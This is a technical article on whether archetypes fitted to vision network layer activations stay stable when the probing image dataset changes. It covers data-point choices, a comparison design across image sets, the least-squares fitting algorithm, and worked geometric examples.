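# Stability of layer-wise archetypes in vision networks when the probing dataset changes

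## What is being tested, and why the choice of images could matter

Archetypal analysis is a statistical method that summarises a dataset by a few extreme points, called archetypes, and describes every other point as a mixture of them. Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published it in 1994. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to an air-pollution project whose computer models often needed 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of ozone chemistry, so the researchers could simulate only a few representative days.

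Researchers now also apply the method to neural networks that classify images. They run a collection of images through a trained network, record each layer's outputs, and fit a handful of archetypes to each layer separately. The archetypes serve as reference points for describing how a layer represents a given image, for instance as mostly one archetype with some of another.

Researchers choose the probing images, and a different collection might have produced different archetypes. A layer's archetypes are stable if they stay the same, or nearly so, when only the image collection changes. In that case, it is reasonable to treat them as properties of the network. If they change a lot, they depend at least partly on the images.

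### Layers, activations and tokens

A vision network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. The first layer takes an image as a grid of pixel values and computes new numbers from them. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for each class the network can predict. The numbers that a layer produces for an image are called the image's activation at that layer. An activation is a list of numbers (a vector), so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and two images that produce similar numbers lie close together in that space. The extremes, corners and distances discussed below are all in this space.

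A layer in a convolutional network passes small filters over a grid. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, using the same weights at every position, so the output is also a grid (a feature map), with one number per filter at each position. ResNet18, a small network in the widely used ResNet family, turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a final grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each. Each position in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this part in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* and found that it grows gradually with depth in ResNets.

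A vision transformer instead treats an image as a sequence of patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, directly to such sequences. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and usually adds one more, the class token, from which it computes the final prediction. Every layer then updates each vector with information from the others through self-attention, an operation whose weights depend on what the vectors contain. Distant parts of an image can therefore influence each other from the first layer. Raghu and colleagues averaged the distance between connected patches over 5,000 images. In large transformers, they found both short and long distances in the lowest layers and only long ones in the highest.

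A token here is the activation vector of one patch in a vision transformer or one grid position in a convolutional network. Each layer produces a set of tokens per image, which a researcher can study individually or combine into one vector for the whole image.

What the vectors represent changes with depth. Early layers encode attributes such as colour and texture, and later layers combine these into objects. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for this pattern. Attempts to rebuild images from their activations also support it. According to the review in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), early layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper layers preserve more of what stays constant across changes in appearance. This is one reason to test each layer separately, because almost any set of photographs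 contains a good range of colours and textures, but some sets lack particular objects, such as horses.

### A frozen network and a changing set of images

The trained network's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so the same photograph always produces the same activation at a given layer, whatever other photographs are in the collection. A new collection changes only which points in activation space are available to study.

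The probing dataset is the set of images that researchers run through the frozen network. It need not be the data the network was trained on. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, list the usual choices: the model's own training or validation images, a labelled set designed for probing, or a different set for each concept under study. They also insist that an explanation should be checked on different data from the data used to produce it, because it can fit the peculiarities of one dataset.

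### Typical members and extreme members

A prototype is any learned point that represents part of a layer's activations. The most familiar kind is the centre of a cluster, which is an average. An archetype is a prototype at the edge of the activations. Alcacer and colleagues describe clustering as finding typical representatives and archetypal analysis as finding extreme ones.

For example, *Archetypal Athletes* (Eugster, 2011) plots minutes played and field goals made for 441 basketball players from the 2009/10 NBA season. Most played under 1,000 minutes and made under 200 field goals, so the average player is somewhere in the lower middle of the plot, unlike any of the three archetypes.

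| Archetype | Minutes played | Field goals made | Nearest real player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific scorer | 3,234 | 793 | Kevin Durant |
| Player who barely appears | 7 | 0 | Dwayne Jones |
| Player with many minutes and few goals | 2,713 | 256 | Jason Kidd |

Every other player is a mixture of the three archetypes. Vince Carter, with 2,310 minutes and 434 goals, is 44% prolific scorer, 23% player who barely appears and 32% player with many minutes and few goals. Mixing the archetypes in those proportions gives about 2,290 minutes and 431 goals, close to his real record. These percentages are his coordinates, which are never negative and sum to one, up to rounding.

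An archetype is itself a weighted average of real data points, under the same rule for the weights. Bolós, Mollar-Gumbau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subarchetypal Analysis* that if the data points are animals, an archetype may therefore be a chimera, a cross between animals that could never breed. In a vision network, an archetype may likewise be a blend of activations that no single image produces.

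### How a different collection could move the extremes

If Durant had missed the season, the average of the remaining 440 players would differ from the old one by fewer than two field goals, but the prolific-scorer archetype would fall by about 25. Archetypes are averages of players in the data, and the next-highest total in Eugster's list is LeBron James's 768, so no archetype could then exceed 768 goals. Alcacer and colleagues accordingly count outliers among the method's weaknesses.

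The same holds for images. Alcacer and colleagues fitted three archetypes to handwritten nines: one narrow and straight, one narrow and sloped, and one wide and straight. If everyone in the collection had written upright, no sloped archetype could have appeared, because no mixture of upright nines gives a sloped one.

There is also an argument that archetypes should be stable. The method minimises the total squared distance between the data points and the region that the archetypes span, and a point inside the region is at distance zero. Adding a thousand middling players inside the triangle would shift the average considerably, but the three archetypes that were best before would still be best. So two image collections with the same extremes could give the same archetypes even if they differ everywhere in between. It is less clear how far this argument applies to a real network, where a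 layer may produce 512 numbers per token but ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions. Nearly every activation then lies somewhat outside the region, so even the activations of ordinary images have some influence on where the archetypes end up.

### Position, description and meaning

"The archetypes are stable" can refer to three different properties, and a test of one does not settle the others.

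*Position* is where the archetypes lie in activation space. The network is frozen, so the axes are the same for every probing dataset, and a researcher can compare the archetypes from two datasets directly.

An image's *description* is its coordinates, meaning how it breaks down into archetypes. If every archetype keeps its place and none is redundant, every image keeps its coordinates. When an archetype moves, the coordinates of some images change and those of others hardly do. If Durant were removed from the data, James would go from 95% prolific scorer to nearly 100% without having played any differently. A player who mixes only two of the archetypes would usually keep his coordinates if the third moved.

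*Meaning* is what a person says an archetype stands for. An archetype is a list of numbers, so people usually interpret it by looking at the images whose activations lie nearest to it. Wedenborg and colleagues, for example, illustrate each archetype with its two nearest training images. The image collection is therefore used twice, first to fit the archetype and then to name it. Even within a single dataset, the choice of example can be arbitrary. Eugster notes that a whole set of players lies near the archetype with seven minutes and no goals, so choosing Dwayne Jones to represent it amounts to a random pick from that set. He adds that any interpretation of the archetypes depends on the given data.

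Without Durant, the prolific scorer archetype changes position but keeps its meaning, since anyone would still call James a prolific scorer. In the opposite case, which matters more here, an archetype sits at exactly the same point for two image collections but gets two different names. A toy example adapted from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how this can happen with a neuron (a single number in a layer's output). The neuron is active only for pets, and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" fits the neuron perfectly, while "dog" misses the cat. If the cat is removed, "dog" and "pet" fit equally well, and a person who looks at the two active pictures will probably say "dog", even though the neuron has not changed. Oikarinen and colleagues say a good explanation should describe which inputs cause a high activation and which do not, but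 without a cat in the dataset, nobody can check whether "dog" is too narrow.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) observed this in a real network, though one for text. They studied an unmodified version of BERT, a language model from Google. They picked a neuron in its last layer, number 221, and read the sentences that activated it most strongly. Among 164,246 sentences from a question-and-answer website, these were questions about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they were reports of events that opened with a date. In a sample of sentences from novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

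Part of their explanation is that the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Within each region, neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset, and each neighbourhood has its own theme. Randomly chosen directions also looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. A coherent theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network represents a concept along that direction.

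The parallel with archetypes is close but incomplete. The network fixes a neuron's direction, so in BERT only the neuron's meaning could change with the dataset. An archetype's position is fitted to the data, so both its position and its meaning can change. The BERT study also used sentences rather than photographs, so the size of the effect may differ in vision networks.

### Why it matters, and where the findings disagree

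People usually study a network on one collection of images so that they can predict how it will treat others. For example, a developer might probe a network for tissue slides with images from one hospital and find an archetype that she calls "inflamed tissue". A second hospital uses a different stain. If the archetype's position depended on the first hospital's slides, it may be a poor reference point for the new ones, making their coordinates misleading. If the position holds but the name fit only the first collection, she may conclude that a slide is "mostly inflamed tissue" when the network has responded to the dye.

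Published findings differ on how much the choice of images matters. Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, call the archetypes of convolutional networks and vision transformers "robust, dataset-independent". But Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations of the same vision network in terms of named concepts change greatly with the probing dataset.

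## Choosing the layers, the activations and the image sets to compare

Two findings about stability are comparable only if the researchers recorded the same kind of activation and changed the images in a similar way. Researchers make both choices before fitting the archetypes, and either choice can determine the result.

### What counts as one data point

Archetypal analysis takes a list of points, and a layer can supply that list in several ways. Take two common networks that read images of 224 by 224 pixels. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with four stages, which are groups of layers that share a grid size. Its first stage outputs a grid of 56 × 56 positions with 256 numbers at each, or 802,816 numbers per image. Its last stage outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, consists of 12 blocks that each output 196 patch tokens and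 a class token, all of 768 numbers. For 10,000 images, the options are:

| Data point | ResNet-50, first stage | ResNet-50, last stage | ViT-B/16, any block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, flattened into one vector | 10,000 points of 802,816 numbers | 10,000 of 100,352 | 10,000 of 150,528 (patch tokens only) |
| Average over all positions | 10,000 of 256 | 10,000 of 2,048 | 10,000 of 768 |
| One fixed position | 10,000 of 256 | 10,000 of 2,048 | 10,000 of 768 |
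| Every position or patch | 31.36 million of 256 | 490,000 of 2,048 | 1.96 million of 768 |
| Class token | none | none | 10,000 of 768 |

Flattening keeps everything, including where each pattern occurs. But a dog on the left and the same dog on the right fill different entries of the vector, so they look like different things. The flattened vectors also have too many dimensions. Three points on a sheet of paper form a triangle with none of them inside, and in general, when a space has at least as many dimensions as there are points, every point is a corner of the convex hull (barring exact coincidences). With 10,000 images and 802,816 dimensions, every image is therefore extreme, so being extreme doesn't distinguish one image from another.

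Shorter vectors reduce this problem without removing it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) kept a random few of the 512 numbers that a trained ResNet18 computes for each image. They counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the convex hull of a million training images, and found 90% with 10 of the numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. So even when a data point has only 256 numbers, nearly every new image probably lies outside the hull of the old ones and can therefore influence the archetypes' positions.

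Averaging over positions gives short vectors but discards location and mixes everything in the image. An object that covers two of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last stage contributes only 4% of the average. Averages also lie inside the convex hull of their tokens, so archetypes of averages are less extreme than archetypes of tokens. These drawbacks are worth accepting in the last stage because ResNet-50's classifier takes exactly this average as input. The network makes no such use of the average in the first stage.

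Separate tokens keep local content. Using the token at one fixed position, such as the centre, gives one point per image but misses content elsewhere. Using all positions includes that content and gives many more points, but they are far from independent, since 1.96 million patch tokens come from only 10,000 images. Researchers should therefore resample whole images to measure how much the archetypes vary between samples.

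What a patch token represents also depends on which tokens the network uses to classify. Raghu and colleagues compared transformers that classify from the class token with transformers that classify from the average of all tokens. In the last block of the class-token version, each patch token still corresponded most closely to its own patch of the image. This link was much weaker in the averaging version, where a single token supported classification about as well as all the tokens pooled. An archetype of patch tokens might therefore represent striped fur in the class-token network and a picture of a zebra in the averaging network. Raghu and colleagues also found that tokens at the border of an image resembled other border positions. An archetype could therefore represent the edge of the picture, which would make it stable across any image sets but uninformative about what they show.

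The class token gives one vector per image, and the network predicts from its value in the last block. It is a poor choice in early layers because, before the first block, it is the same learned vector for every image, so its archetypes would agree perfectly whatever the images were. Raghu and colleagues found that in the first half of the network, the class token passes mostly through skip connections, which carry a vector past a computation unchanged. The class tokens of different images may therefore still be close together after several blocks, and their archetypes may agree only because the tokens vary so little.

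### Which layers to record

Recording every layer takes a lot of compute and storage, and neighbouring layers are often similar. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares convolutional networks of different depths only at the layers that downsample and the final fully connected layers. For ResNet-50, recording the outputs of the four stages serves the same purpose.

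A transformer has no such natural breaks, and each block offers several places to record. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) recorded at eight places per block and found that the best one for training a simple classifier depends on the dataset. The number of dimensions also depends on where the researcher records, because one operation inside the block widens each token to four times its length. Researchers usually record the output of the whole block.

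Relative depth is a poor guide to matching layers between a ResNet and a vision transformer. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembles roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer, and the upper half resembles about the next third. The last third of the transformer does not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

### A ladder of dataset changes

The new probing dataset can be anything from a fresh sample of the same photographs to a set of X-rays. Ordering these changes from mild to severe is useful because a failure means something different at each step.

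The mildest change is to draw another random sample from the same image set. If the archetypes differ here, the cause is the fitting method or the sample size, and the researcher cannot interpret harsher changes until they have dealt with it. Such differences are a real possibility. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that identical sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, can learn sharply different dictionaries from similar datasets. The agreement between samples is also the refit baseline, the level to expect when nothing important has changed.

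A stronger change is to use other classes from the same source, which alters the objects in the pictures but not the way people collected them. The usual source is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of photographs. According to *An unsupervised tour*, 95% of the images show artefacts or animals, in a ratio of 55 to 45. A random split of the classes therefore leaves plenty of each in both halves. Putting animals in one set and artefacts in the other is a much harder test. A failure in a late layer would be unsurprising, since the two sets contain different objects. A failure in an early layer would be more surprising and should prompt a search for some uncontrolled difference.

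Moving to another photographic set also changes the framing, the cameras and how often each subject appears. If the archetypes are not stable across the two sets, they depend on the collection, but the comparison does not show which of these differences is responsible. The existing evidence is indirect. Raghu and colleagues say they saw no meaningful difference between the representations of images from ImageNet and from JFT-300M, a Google collection, but they give no figures, and they analysed the similarity of layers rather than extreme points. Ramaswamy and colleagues found large differences between two photographic sets, but they studied named concepts rather than archetypes.

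The most severe change is to another domain. Odonnat and colleagues used clipart, sketches and photographs with added noise or blur. Wedenborg and colleagues, in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, used satellite images and medical images of tissue, skin and blood cells, though mostly with networks trained on those images. Sketches remove most colour and texture but keep familiar objects, while satellite images change the objects as well. If archetypes are stable across sets of photographs but not across domains, they may still describe well how the network represents photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing images that resemble the training data. The instability would matter to someone who wants to use the same archetypes on both domains. Stability across domains would be the best evidence that archetypes reflect the network rather than the probing images, provided they are not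 trivial ones such as image borders.

### What has to stay the same

Two image sets usually differ in more than their subject. Each uncontrolled difference can make stable archetypes look unstable, and most can also hide real instability.

The number of images affects extremes more than averages. Suppose each image gives one number, drawn from a normal distribution, and K, the number of archetypes, is two. The archetypes are then the smallest and largest values. The largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 images, and about 4.4 among 100,000. Adding images from the same source therefore tends to move the archetypes outwards.

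Osting, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of archetypal analysis*, prove that the archetypes converge as the sample grows if the data come from a bounded distribution and there is a single best solution. If the distribution is unbounded, the archetypes have no limit, because the hull keeps growing. Activations are bounded because pixel values are, but a sample of practical size may be nowhere near the bound. For data that fill a convex region of *d* dimensions, they also prove that the fitting error approaches its limit at least as fast as (log *N* / *N*)^(1/*d*), where *N* is the number of points. Going from 10,000 points to a million shrinks that expression eightfold in two dimensions, but by less than 2% in 256. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the error should fall faster for activations that occupy fewer dimensions. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a large sample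 makes the number of points irrelevant, and the simple remedy is to use the same number from each image set.

Image sets of equal size can still be too small, because two fits to small samples of the same set may differ so much that they hide a real effect of changing the dataset. Raghu and colleagues normally used 10,240 images and saw no noticeable effect when they used only 2,560. That result may not apply to archetypes, because they were measuring how similarly two layers arrange a whole set of images, and an archetype may depend on only a few.

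Differences in resolution and preprocessing can look like a change of domain. EuroSAT, the satellite set that Wedenborg and colleagues used, has images of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarged to 224, they contain no fine detail, so an early-layer archetype for fine texture would vanish whether or not the pictures came from a satellite. Shrinking both sets until they are blurred, however, could hide a real difference. Cropping and colour normalisation must also be the same for both sets. A less obvious problem is batch normalisation, which rescales activations in ResNets. In training mode it uses the average and spread of the current batch, so an image's activation depends on the other images in the batch even though the weights are frozen. The network has to run in evaluation mode, which uses stored values.

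Class balance affects archetypes because the fitting error sums squared distances over all data points. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal, a set of labelled photographs, and in 0.5% of those in ADE20k, a set of labelled scenes. In samples of 5,000, that is 600 images against 25. If each dog image lay three units outside the region the archetypes span, dogs would add 5,400 to the error in the first set and 225 in the second. With only a few archetypes to place, the method is therefore more likely to put one near dogs in the first set, even though both sets contain them. Imbalance can also hide instability, because two sets with the same dominant subject may give the same archetypes even when their rarer subjects differ completely.

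Researchers routinely standardise data, but doing so separately for each image set can distort the comparison. Suppose a channel, one of the numbers at each position, has the value 6 for some photograph. In a set where that channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the standardised value is 1. In a set with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, it is 4. The archetypes then seem to have moved, even though the activation is the same. Separate standardisation can also hide real differences. If sketches shift all the activations in one direction, it removes the shift and makes the sets look more alike than they are. A researcher should compute the scaling once, on a reference set, and apply it to every set. Alternatively, each token can be normalised by its own mean and spread, as Wedenborg and colleagues do in their token-level polytopes. This involves no other image, but it discards differences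 in overall magnitude.

### A worked design

The following design would test ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, both trained to classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that the training objective is a crucial factor in whether similarities between models on one image set also hold on another. If the two networks had different objectives, a difference between their results might come from the objectives rather than from convolution or attention.

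The layers are the four stage outputs of ResNet-50 and the outputs of blocks 1, 3, 7 and 12 of ViT-B/16. Block 3 corresponds roughly to the middle of the ResNet and block 7 to its end, according to Raghu and colleagues' matching. Each layer has two kinds of data point: the average over positions (patch tokens only in the transformer) and ten randomly chosen tokens per image. The class token is added only at block 12. Sampling ten tokens per image keeps the number of points equal across layers, but a single unusual token among the 3,136 in ResNet-50's first stage has a 99.7% chance of being left out.

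ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, none of which the networks saw in training. Five per class go into a reference set that fixes the scaling. From the rest, the researcher draws 250 animal classes and 250 artefact classes with 20 images each, 10,000 in total, and makes these comparisons:

| Change | One set of 5,000 | The other set of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample | 10 images from each of the 500 classes | The other 10 images from each class |
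| Other classes, mixed | 125 animal and 125 artefact classes | The remaining 250 classes |
| Other classes, separated | 250 animal classes | 250 artefact classes |
| Another photographic set | Half of the ImageNet images | Pascal |
| Sketches | Half of the ImageNet images | Sketches from DomainNet, a multi-style collection |
| Resolution alone | Half of the ImageNet images | The same images, reduced to 64 pixels and enlarged |
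| Satellite images | The reduced and enlarged ImageNet images | EuroSAT |

All the comparisons within ImageNet divide the same 10,000 images, so any difference between their results must come from how the images are divided. Pascal's class balance cannot be matched exactly to ImageNet's because the two datasets have different class lists. If agreement falls no further for Pascal than it does in the separated-classes comparison between animals and artefacts, a difference in subject matter could explain the whole drop.

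Each outside set and the reduced photographs also need a second sample of 5,000 as their own refit baseline, which makes 14 sets. *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2019) reports 50 fits per handwritten digit with different random seeds, and a comparison with random images of the same digit to show how much agreement arises by chance. To match that number, we can use ten fresh draws of images with five random starts each, for 50 fits per set. With 17 combinations of layer and data point, the total is 11,900 fits for one value of K. The ten draws are less informative for Pascal than for ImageNet because Ramaswamy and colleagues' version of Pascal has 10,103 images. Two samples of 5,000 use nearly all of them, so each new draw mostly reshuffles the same photographs.

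## Fitting archetypes to one layer

Finding the archetypes in a layer's recorded activations is a least-squares problem. Cutler and Breiman (1994) formulated it in *Archetypal Analysis* using two sets of weights, one to build the archetypes from the data points and one to rebuild the data points from the archetypes.

### The objective

Put the activations in a table X with one row per data point, so that X has N rows and M columns. The method looks for two tables of weights, C and S, that minimise

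‖X − SCX‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. All the weights are non-negative, and each row of C and S sums to one. The table below gives the matrix sizes for 5,000 averaged activations from the last stage of ResNet-50 and ten archetypes.

| Symbol | Rows × columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5,000 × 2,048 | The activations |
| C | 10 × 5,000 | The recipe for each archetype, meaning how much of each data point goes into it |
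| CX | 10 × 2,048 | The archetypes, as points in activation space |
| S | 5,000 × 10 | The coordinates of each data point |
| SCX | 5,000 × 2,048 | The approximation of each activation |

The condition on C keeps the archetypes inside the convex hull of the data, and the condition on S lets us read a row of S as percentages.

Alcacer and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every activation, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves C and S unchanged. Dividing each channel by its own spread, however, changes which activations are far apart, so the best archetypes may become different mixtures of the images.

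The rest of this section uses a small example in two dimensions. The data are the 15 points with whole-number coordinates inside or on the edges of the triangle with corners (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). With K = 3, the best archetypes are the three corners. Every point is then an exact mixture of them, so the error is zero. No other choice achieves this, because archetypes cannot lie outside the triangle and no smaller triangle contains all three corners.

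For instance, the point (1,2) has coordinates 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, since 0.25 × (0,0) + 0.25 × (4,0) + 0.5 × (0,4) = (1,2).

### The alternating algorithm

Finding C and S together is hard, but finding either one is easy while the other stays fixed. The standard algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Choose K data points as starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed. For each data point, find the closest point in the region that the archetypes span. The weights that produce this closest point are the data point's row of S.
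3. Hold S fixed and improve one archetype. Subtract from each data point what the other archetypes contribute to it. Multiply each remainder by the data point's weight on this archetype, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared weights. This gives the ideal position. If it lies outside the convex hull of the data, use the closest point inside. Then do the same for the next archetype.
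4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose the starting archetypes in the example are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,2). The squared error is 8.0, and half of it comes from the point (0,4), which is two units above the nearest archetype. Applying step 3 to the third archetype moves it to about (0.18, 2.88). The error is 1.9 after all the points get new coordinates. Later rounds move the archetype closer to (0,4).

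No step can increase the error, so the error settles, though not necessarily at the lowest possible value. Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui (2014) point out in *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* that this kind of scheme is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer reduce the error.

Fitting is difficult because the problem is not convex. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions is also a best solution. Here, swapping the labels of the archetypes at (0,0) and (4,0) gives a second solution with zero error. Halfway between these two solutions, both archetypes are at (2,0), and the approximation of the data point (4,0) is two units off. Good solutions can therefore have worse ones between them, and the algorithm can stop at a local minimum with more error than the best solution.

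Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, prove that the solution is in general unique up to the order of the archetypes. Their theorem rules out one ambiguity found in many other factorisations, where one can replace the components with blends of one another and adjust the weights to compensate, with no change in the error. The theorem requires each archetype to draw on at least one data point that no other archetype uses. Alcacer and colleagues state it with a further condition, that each archetype has a data point made of that archetype alone. Mørup and Hansen add that local minima may still prevent the algorithm from finding the best solution.

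The theorem also allows different solutions with the same error. Osting and colleagues prove that when data fill a disc evenly, the best K archetypes (for K of three or more) are the corners of a regular polygon on the rim, and every rotation of the polygon is equally good. If a layer's activations formed a round cloud like this, two fits to the same images could give different archetypes.

#### Starting points

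Cutler and Breiman chose the starting archetypes at random from the data. Mørup and Hansen proposed FurthestSum, which picks one data point at random, repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance to those already chosen, and finally replaces the random first point in the same way. In the example, if the first point is (1,1), FurthestSum adds (4,0) and (0,4) and then replaces (1,1) with (0,0), so the algorithm would start at the exact answer.

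FurthestSum is efficient, but it can mislead a stability test. It chooses only its first point at random and later discards it, so repeated fits to the same data often begin from nearly the same points. These fits may agree even if quite different archetypes would fit equally well, which would make the refit baseline look more stable than it should. Random starts reach a wider range of solutions, including more poor ones. A reasonable compromise is to use several random starts for each fit, keep the result with the lowest error, and compare the fits chosen this way. AA++, a newer method that Alcacer and colleagues describe, falls between FurthestSum and random starts. It draws each new starting point at random, with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the region that the chosen points already span.

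#### Cost

Mørup and Hansen replace the exact solutions in steps 2 and 3 with small downhill steps, which makes the work per update roughly proportional to N × M × K. For the 5,000 averaged activations above, that is about 100 million multiplications, which take well under a second on a laptop. For all 1.96 million patch tokens of 10,000 images in ViT-B/16, it is about 15 billion, and one fit can take a hundred or more updates. Chen and colleagues solve each step exactly with a faster method. In their tests on handwritten digits, the time per iteration grew about linearly with the number of data points but faster than linearly with the number of archetypes.

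The algorithm needs only the inner products between data points, so the large size of flattened layers is less of a problem. For 5,000 flattened activations from ResNet-50's first stage, it can use a table of 25 million inner products instead of 4 billion activation values.

Another way to save time is to fit the archetypes to a subset of the data. *Coresets for Archetypal Analysis* (Mair and Brefeld, 2019) constructs a small weighted subset in two passes over the data and proves guarantees for it. According to Alcacer and colleagues, these guarantees concern the approximation error. Two sets of archetypes can have similar errors but different positions, so a stability test that uses subsets should vary the subset across the refits in its baseline.

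### Which changes in the data move the archetypes

The example makes the geometric argument for stability precise and shows where that argument fails. The table gives the best archetypes for five versions of the fit.

| Data | K | Best archetypes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 points | 3 | (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) | 0 |
| The 15 points and 1,000 copies of (1,1) | 3 | (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) | 0 |
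| The 12 points with height 2 or less | 4 | (0,0), (4,0), (2,2), (0,2) | 0 |
| The same 12 points | 3 | About (0,0), (3.9,0.1), (0.4,2) | 1.0 |
| The same 12 points and 1,000 copies of (2,2) | 3 | About (0,0.6), (3.9,0), (2,2) | 2.4 |

Adding 1,000 copies of (1,1) is like adding many unremarkable photographs to the probing dataset. The average of the data moves from (1.33, 1.33) to almost exactly (1,1). The centres from k-means, a clustering method that represents each group by its average, also move. With three clusters, one centre goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1,1), and the other two shift as well. The archetypes do not move, because the new points lie inside the triangle and add nothing to the error, which was already zero. The point (1,2) also keeps its coordinates.

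Suppose we remove every point with a height above 2 from the original 15. This removes only three points, but one of them is the corner (0,4). The hull becomes a four-sided shape with new corners at (2,2) and (0,2). No triangle inside it covers all the data, so it takes four archetypes to bring the error back to zero. The point (1,2) is still in the data, but it is now described as half (0,2) and half (2,2), neither of which was an archetype before.

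So archetypes should stay in place when a new probing dataset changes how often each kind of image occurs, but not when it lacks the images with the most extreme activations. For example, datasets with 5% and 20% dogs could give the same archetypes, but one with no dogs could not if dogs produce the activations at one of the corners.

The second half of that lesson depends on the rule that archetypes must be mixtures of the data. The original triangle still contains all 12 remaining points, so its corners would still give zero error, but archetypal analysis cannot choose them because no mixture of the remaining points reaches (0,4). Javadi and Montanari (2019) study a variant that relaxes this rule. As Alcacer and colleagues summarise it, the variant balances the approximation error against the archetypes' distance from the convex hull of the data. With a mild enough penalty on that distance,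 it could put an archetype at or near the missing corner. This works here because the remaining points still trace the sides of the triangle, but activations may not outline a missing corner so clearly.

#### Fewer archetypes than corners

The claim that frequency does not matter assumes that there are enough archetypes for all the corners. In the last two rows of the table, there are only three archetypes for a four-cornered shape, so some points must lie outside the triangle, and the best fit depends on how many points there are in each place. When every point occurs once, the top archetype settles near (0.4, 2), which leaves (2,2) some way outside. Adding 1,000 copies of (2,2) does not change the hull, but an archetype moves to that corner, and the archetype that was at (0,0) moves up the left side.

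A real layer resembles the cases in the last two rows. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, nearly every activation is a corner, but a researcher fits perhaps ten archetypes.

The frequency of images in the probing dataset should affect the archetypes more when the reconstruction error is larger. If ten archetypes reproduce the activations almost exactly, changing how often images appear has little effect. But two datasets with the same extreme activations could give clearly different archetypes if those ten leave half of the variation unexplained. A claim that a layer's archetypes are stable is therefore hard to interpret without the reconstruction error.

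In Osting and colleagues' formulation for an unlimited sample, the archetypes must lie in the convex hull of everything the distribution can produce. This constraint depends only on which activations occur. Within the hull, the best archetypes minimise the average squared distance to the data, which also depends on how often each activation occurs.

### How many archetypes to fit

With K = 1, the best archetype is the mean of the data, so it is as sensitive to the mix of images as any average. With K ≥ 2, at least one best solution has all its archetypes on the boundary of the hull. Osting and colleagues construct a dataset for which one of three archetypes can also sit inside the hull without increasing the error, which makes its position partly arbitrary. Their example shows that the claim by Alcacer and colleagues that archetypes always lie on the boundary is slightly too strong.

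The best possible error cannot rise as K increases, so the error alone cannot determine K. The usual method is to plot the error against K and look for where the improvement levels off. For the 15 points, the squared error is 46.7 with one archetype and zero with three, so three is the obvious choice. For the 12 points, the error reaches zero only at four. The natural number of archetypes can therefore change with the images. A comparison between two datasets still needs the same K for both, since otherwise at least one archetype has no counterpart. Repeating the comparison for several values of K is sensible.

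Fitting too many archetypes also causes instability. If four are fitted to the original triangle, three must be at the corners, but the fourth can be anywhere inside without affecting the error. Two fits would probably put it in different places, and the difference would give no information about the network or the images.

Coordinates can also be ambiguous. In the four-cornered shape, the point (1,1) is half (0,0) and half (2,2), but it is also a quarter (0,0), a quarter (4,0) and half (0,2). According to Alcacer and colleagues, this problem arises when the number of archetypes, K, is greater than M + 1, where M is the number of dimensions. This is unusual in practice because real data have many dimensions. By that rule, a layer with 2,048 numbers per activation avoids the problem. But if an early layer's activations vary mainly along a few directions, ten archetypes may be nearly redundant,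 and several mixtures of them may fit an image almost equally well.

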